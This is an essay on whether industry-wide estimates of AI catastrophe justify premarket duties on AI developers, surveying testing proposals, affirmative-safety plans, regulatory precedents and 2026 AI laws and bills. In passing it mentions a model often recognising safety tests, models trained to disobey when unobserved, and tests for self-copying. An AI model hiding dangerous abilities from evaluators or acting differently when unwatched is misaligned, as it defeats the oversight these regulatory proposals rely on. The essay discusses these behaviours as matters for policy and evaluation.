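A 10% chance that AI ends humanity within a decade covers all releases together, not each one. Axios called odds of 10% or 20% "chilling" if people take them at face value, and its earlier column about boarding a plane at such odds treated them as the risk of a single flight. Treating them that way is an example of the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what is true of a group is true of each member. If each of 300 releases had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving the decade would be 0.9^300, or about 1 in 53 trillion, whereas someone who gives 10% for the decade puts the chance of surviving it at 90%.

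Replacing the 10% with 1 in 2,850 makes the mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose a doctor expects three of her 300 patients to have heart attacks this year. For a patient she has never met, 1% is a reasonable estimate. Once she has examined a young runner and an old smoker with chest pains, she should no longer give both of them that estimate.

Like the examination, a test can separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. In the example with ten dangerous releases and 290 lesser ones, a test that flags 90% of the dangerous releases and mistakenly flags 10% of the others would flag nine of the ten and 29 of the 290. A flagged model would then have a 9 in 38 chance of being one of the dangerous ones, and its risk would be about 1 in 440. A model that passed would have a risk of about 1 in 13,800, roughly 30 times lower. Debating the industry-wide 10% figure could not reveal this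 difference.

About half of the risk remaining after a pass comes from the one dangerous model the test missed. A pass would be even weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models could recognise the test, as Claude Opus 5 often could.

Examining a model's capability is only the first step. Raman and colleagues recommend a cheap standard test first, then intensive work by experts if the score is worrying. The experts should give the model tools and extra training, because its users will. Autonomy needs its own tests, because a model that can only answer questions needs a person to do the damage. These tests could check, for example, whether the model can copy itself to other computers or carry out open-ended AI research without help.

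Access to a model can matter as much as its ability. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after an accident. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and train away the safeguards. For such models, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold well below expert ability, perhaps halfway to it. A less capable model that anyone can download could therefore warrant a higher risk estimate than a stronger one behind a company's filters.

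That depends on whether the filters work. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues considered virtually all such safeguards unreliable and wanted some thresholds applied without counting them. Developers have since built stronger ones, but a regulator would still need evidence that people had tried hard to defeat them and that the safeguards covered everyone using the model. Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, didn't cover its contractors' chats for eleven months.

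A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to make its risk estimate low. In her plan for a government-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse has a team separate from the people who manage the risks re-estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Koessler and colleagues also suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much the model helps someone obtain a pathogen, another how much it helps release one, and so on. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total towards the answer the company wants.

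## Can the figures justify a premarket burden?

Before a manufacturer can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA doesn't need evidence against the drug to keep it off the market. Advocates of premarket rules for AI have laws like this in mind. They can concede that an industry-wide 10% probability of catastrophe is not an estimate of the next model's risk, because the law can require a manufacturer to test a drug without anyone first estimating that drug's danger.

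Drug law requires a lot of manufacturers, though, and a government could require much less of AI developers. A weak reason might justify a light burden even if it couldn't justify a heavy one.

### Four burdens

| Burden | What the developer must do before release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell a regulator what it is about to release | It may release the model |
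| Mandatory testing | Test for specified dangers and report the results | It may release the model |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a given use | It has not met its duty |
| Approval | Wait for a regulator's permission | It usually has to wait |

The last column matters most. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under a rule that required only testing, a developer in that position could report the result and release the model. Under affirmative safety, it would have to wait until it had either ruled out the danger or shown that its safeguards were good enough. A government can also combine burdens, for example by requiring tests and letting a regulator block any model that does badly on them. But the regulator would then need evidence against the model, so the developer could still release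 it if the evidence was unclear.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for each burden depends on the figures. Suppose developers release 300 frontier models in a decade and testing costs $50 million per model, or $15 billion in total. Suppose an approval system costs $2 trillion, mostly by delaying medicines and other benefits. If each life is valued at $1 million, less than a tenth of what US transport regulators use, the death of all 8.3 billion people would be a loss of $8,300 trillion. A burden is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least that cost divided by $8,300 trillion.

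| | Testing | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over the decade | $15 billion | $2 trillion |
| Reduction in risk that would repay it | 0.00018 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| The same reduction as a share of a 10% risk | 0.002% | 0.24% |
| The same reduction as a share of a 0.03% risk | 0.6% | 80% |

The 10% is Hubinger's figure. The 0.03% is the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050, treated as if the whole risk fell within the decade. Even at 0.03%, testing would be worthwhile if it prevented one in 170 of the expected catastrophes, while the approval system would have to prevent four in five. A legislator can therefore require tests without deciding whether Hubinger or the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she has to decide that before setting up an approval system this expensive. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would reject even testing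 as a way to prevent catastrophe, though he might still want it to prevent smaller disasters.

Because the loss is so large, almost any benefit looks worth the burden, so the difference between the two columns is more reliable than either column alone. An approval system that missed every dangerous model would be worthless even if the risk were 10%.

### The proposals for affirmative safety

Advocates of affirmative safety want at least the third burden. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator list the kinds of catastrophe AI might cause and set a separate risk limit for each. As illustrations, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They don't say what period or unit each limit applies to. If a developer could run a 1 in 100,000 risk with every model, the total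 risk from 300 releases would be about 0.3%.

The developer's evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or the way it was trained. For example, a novice might train a model by giving it feedback, and an expert could then check whether the model had learned the task or only how to produce answers that sounded right to the novice. In another test, researchers would mix ordinary models with some they had trained to disobey when nobody seemed to be watching. The developer would have to identify the disobedient ones by examining the models' internal workings while they answered questions that all of them answered alike.

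Wasil and colleagues open with expert warnings, citing the 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Amodei's estimate, from a podcast that year, of a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe. They conclude from these warnings that governments have a responsibility to manage the risk. But they put the burden of proof on developers because nuclear power and other high-risk industries already work this way, and they use the warnings only to place AI among those industries. Their argument would be much the same if Amodei had said 5%, so doubts about his number matter far less to it than doubts about whether AI resembles a nuclear reactor.

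Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, cites the same estimate from Amodei in recommendations addressed to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. To argue for haste, he quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's view that loss of control could come in "as little as a few years". He objects that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's, presume a model is safe until someone shows it is dangerous. He would reverse this presumption and require evidence of safety before a company builds a powerful system and again before it releases one.

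Miotti's plan is also much closer to a ban than Wasil and colleagues' plan. He would forbid companies to train any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, which he says is roughly the size of ChatGPT, and let only an international project exceed that limit. California's law on frontier models starts at a hundred times that amount, so under his cap no company could build the models the law covers, however good its evidence of safety. Affirmative safety would apply only to models below the cap.

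Both proposals borrow a limit of 0.1% from US nuclear regulation. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 0.1% is a share of other risks that Americans already face. If one person in 500 dies of cancer each year, a reactor may add only about 1 in 500,000 to that risk, which is a far stricter limit than 1 in 1,000. Miotti instead describes the limit as a maximum 0.1% chance that a reactor raises cancer risks nearby.

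### A rule for the whole class

Airports X-ray every suitcase, even when nobody suspects its owner, because staff can't spot the rare one that contains a bomb just by looking. Premarket rules for AI would work the same way. If ten of the next 300 models are dangerous and nobody knows which, it makes sense to examine all 300. That reasoning doesn't assume that the figure for the group is also the figure for each model, so it answers the objection that the two are different.

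But the comparison supports X-rays better than it supports requiring proof of safety. A harmless suitcase gets through an X-ray in seconds. If an airport instead made each passenger prove that they would never become violent, it would ground nearly everyone, because even harmless people can't prove that. Likewise, requiring drug trials is fair partly because a safe drug can pass them. A safe AI model might be unable to prove that it is safe, whatever share of the models in its class is dangerous.

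An opponent can also question whether the figures refer to the right class of systems. Hubinger's 10% is a credence about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, not a finding about the models on sale this year. Advocates can reply that legislators are slow and that a law passed now will still be in force when those systems arrive. That is a good reason to pass a law early, but not to treat every model as superintelligence. The law could require a cheap test of whether a model can do AI research by itself, and demand a full safety case only from developers whose models can.

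### Objections to a gate at release

Delay is the most familiar burden. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, complains that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines do, but an airliner can stay in service for decades. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. If a model would lead for six months, a 60-day review would use up a third of that lead. But if every rival also has to wait 60 days, no company loses its place, and the main drawback is that customers get each model two months later. Anyone who thinks extra time for safety research lowers the risk would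 count part of the delay as a benefit.

Developers can also object that blocking a model achieves nothing if rivals already sell one that is just as dangerous. US law sometimes accepts this kind of reasoning, letting manufacturers sell many medical devices after showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it rated Opus 5 mainly by comparison with Fable 5. The method is quick, but small differences can build up from one product to the next. A metal hip implant that reached American patients this way failed so often that its maker recalled it in 2010. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by allowing comparisons only with models that an outside evaluator had fully examined.

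A harder problem for affirmative safety is that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Advocates see this ignorance as the reason for the rule. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Feynman wrote that because nobody fully understood the damage, the safe landings of those flights did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe.

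Feynman's warning is a strong reason not to treat past luck as proof. But a requirement that no developer can meet is a ban. For now, developers can often argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic does. That argument gets harder to make as models beat the tests, so the same law could be a moderate burden on today's models and close to a ban on their successors. An advocate who expects superintelligence to be deadly would be content with that. Legislators should still know that they may be voting for a near-ban, because a 10% credence might persuade them to require evidence but not to stop development altogether.

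A gate at release may also come too late, as it would have for the Hugging Face attack. Since AI can build better AI entirely inside a company, Hubinger's figure supports checks before a developer uses a model internally better than it supports checks before the model is sold. Miotti's gate would avoid this problem because it comes before development.

A power to shut systems down could supplement premarket requirements or replace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it counts only incidents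 outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

Approval gives officials power they could misuse. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that without clear limits in law, an administration could punish a company whose model it considers "too woke". Misuse would be easier if officials could refuse a model because of an industry-wide probability, since a 10% risk from AI as a whole would be grounds for refusing any model, including one that had passed every test. To prevent that, a law would have to list the findings about a model that justify refusing it, and let the developer challenge them in court.

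### What other laws relied on

Congress has imposed premarket burdens on other industries with very different amounts of evidence.

| Law | Burden | Evidence about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | A licence for each reactor | Known physics and the effects of nuclear weapons, but no accident at a commercial plant |
| Drug law, 1938 | Evidence of safety, with sale allowed if the FDA didn't object within a set time | More than 100 deaths from one untested medicine |
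| Drug law, 1962 | Approval, with evidence that the drug also works | Thousands of birth defects from thalidomide, mostly outside the US |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | 90 days' notice before making a new chemical | Harm from earlier chemicals, such as PCBs |

The drug laws support the advocates on one point, since Congress made companies test their drugs without first requiring a finding against any particular one. But both laws followed disasters that people could count. In 1937, a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing it for toxicity. The FDA now has decades of experience with failed candidates. According to Amodei, its reviewers expect that a new candidate may well be useless, and may well be dangerous even if it works. That expectation is based on many trials, and there is no similar record for an AI catastrophe.

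Chemicals are a closer match for the claim that a few models out of hundreds may be dangerous. In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress found that some of the many new chemicals might present an unreasonable risk, without saying which. On that basis, it required manufacturers to give notice of a new chemical but not to test it first. In 2016, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide on each new chemical before production could begin. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical or hold it back until it knows more.

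Under the 1976 act, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical already in use might be dangerous before it could require testing, and it often couldn't show this without test results. According to the US Government Accountability Office, by 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on sale when its reviews began. This is a good argument for testing all frontier models, not only those already suspected of being dangerous.

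Nuclear licensing is the advocates' best precedent. Congress required licences before any commercial reactor had an accident and without a reliable estimate of how likely one was. Three years later, a government study estimated that a very bad accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Its experts' guesses at the probability ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year. The regulator did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986.

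This precedent differs from AI licensing in two ways that weaken it. First, physicists knew what a reactor contained and could calculate what would happen if it escaped, whereas the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe involve systems that nobody has built. Second, the federal government had a monopoly on reactors before 1954. Licensing therefore gave companies a new freedom, while an AI licence would restrict what developers are already free to do.

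Regulators who act under a general law may need firmer evidence than Congress does. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level, so it chose the lowest one that industry could achieve. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

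Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times that second example, so the risk would be large enough, but an AI agency would have trouble supporting the estimate. Stevens didn't demand certainty, and he let the agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion backed them. OSHA later met his standard with studies of exposed workers. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it brought back the limit of 1 part per million. An AI agency with only a list of p(doom) figures would have no such studies.

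The benzene decision interpreted one statute, so Congress can still require safety evidence for AI without a finding of significant risk, as it did for drugs. The decision would matter more if Congress used similar words. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that an agency could act when an assessment finds that a developer's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Judges interpreting "significant" would probably look at the benzene case.

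### AI law in December 2026

None of the main AI statutes requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release.

| Law | What triggers the main duties | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training that takes more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| California SB 53 | Training that takes more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
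| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

The EU goes furthest. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a report on each new model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, but developers don't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. The act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, provide for a check before sale, but whether they apply depends on a system's use, not its capability.

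In California, large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's. Amodei counts Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, as the same kind of transparency law.

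No duty in the European, Californian or New York law depends on anyone's p(doom). California defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the harms in the table and sets no percentage. Its numerical thresholds apply to the severity of the harm and the size of the developer. The law also covers harms far less severe than extinction, so a legislator who thinks Hubinger is wrong about superintelligence can still support it out of concern about a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage.

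The US has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

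Practice may be stricter than the order suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration hasn't published the framework behind it. If that description is right, some American models already face the heaviest of the four burdens. Without the framework, the public can't check what evidence officials rely on, or whether anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe plays a part.

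### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's proposals show that a p(doom) does little to determine how AI should be regulated. In Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a version of his interview with Chang, he proposes "required pre-release testing", the second burden in the first table. A developer could comply by running the tests, without proving that the model was safe.

In his June essay, Amodei goes further and calls for outside evaluators to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the assessment showed unacceptable risks. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but aviation law is stricter. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets the safety standards before the agency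 certifies it, whereas under Amodei's plan the government would have to find unacceptable risks before it could block a model.

He also explains why he asked for less before. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day threaten humanity, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency instead. He changed his mind after Mythos showed what such models could do to computer security. His probability estimate had stayed about the same. He had given 10–25% as early as 2023, and Chang quoted the same range to him in 2026. He came to favour a heavier burden because he now had evidence about an actual model.

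Members of Congress have proposed burdens of several weights, and none of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests by government evaluators, and compliance with government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | The government, if a model is dangerous |
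| American AI Security Act | A review by the National Security Agency of 30 days, or 60 if extended | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Those powers address Hubinger's fear better than a check at release does. Hashim and colleagues think the act's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Under the American AI Security Act, MeriTalk reports, a developer may release its model if the government misses its own deadline. Drug makers could do the same under the 1938 drug law.

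Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models and submit to regular outside reviews. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hubinger's 10% would be of little use to the department in such a case, because the judge would want to know what that particular model could do in the near future, and Hubinger has said that the risk from present models is low.
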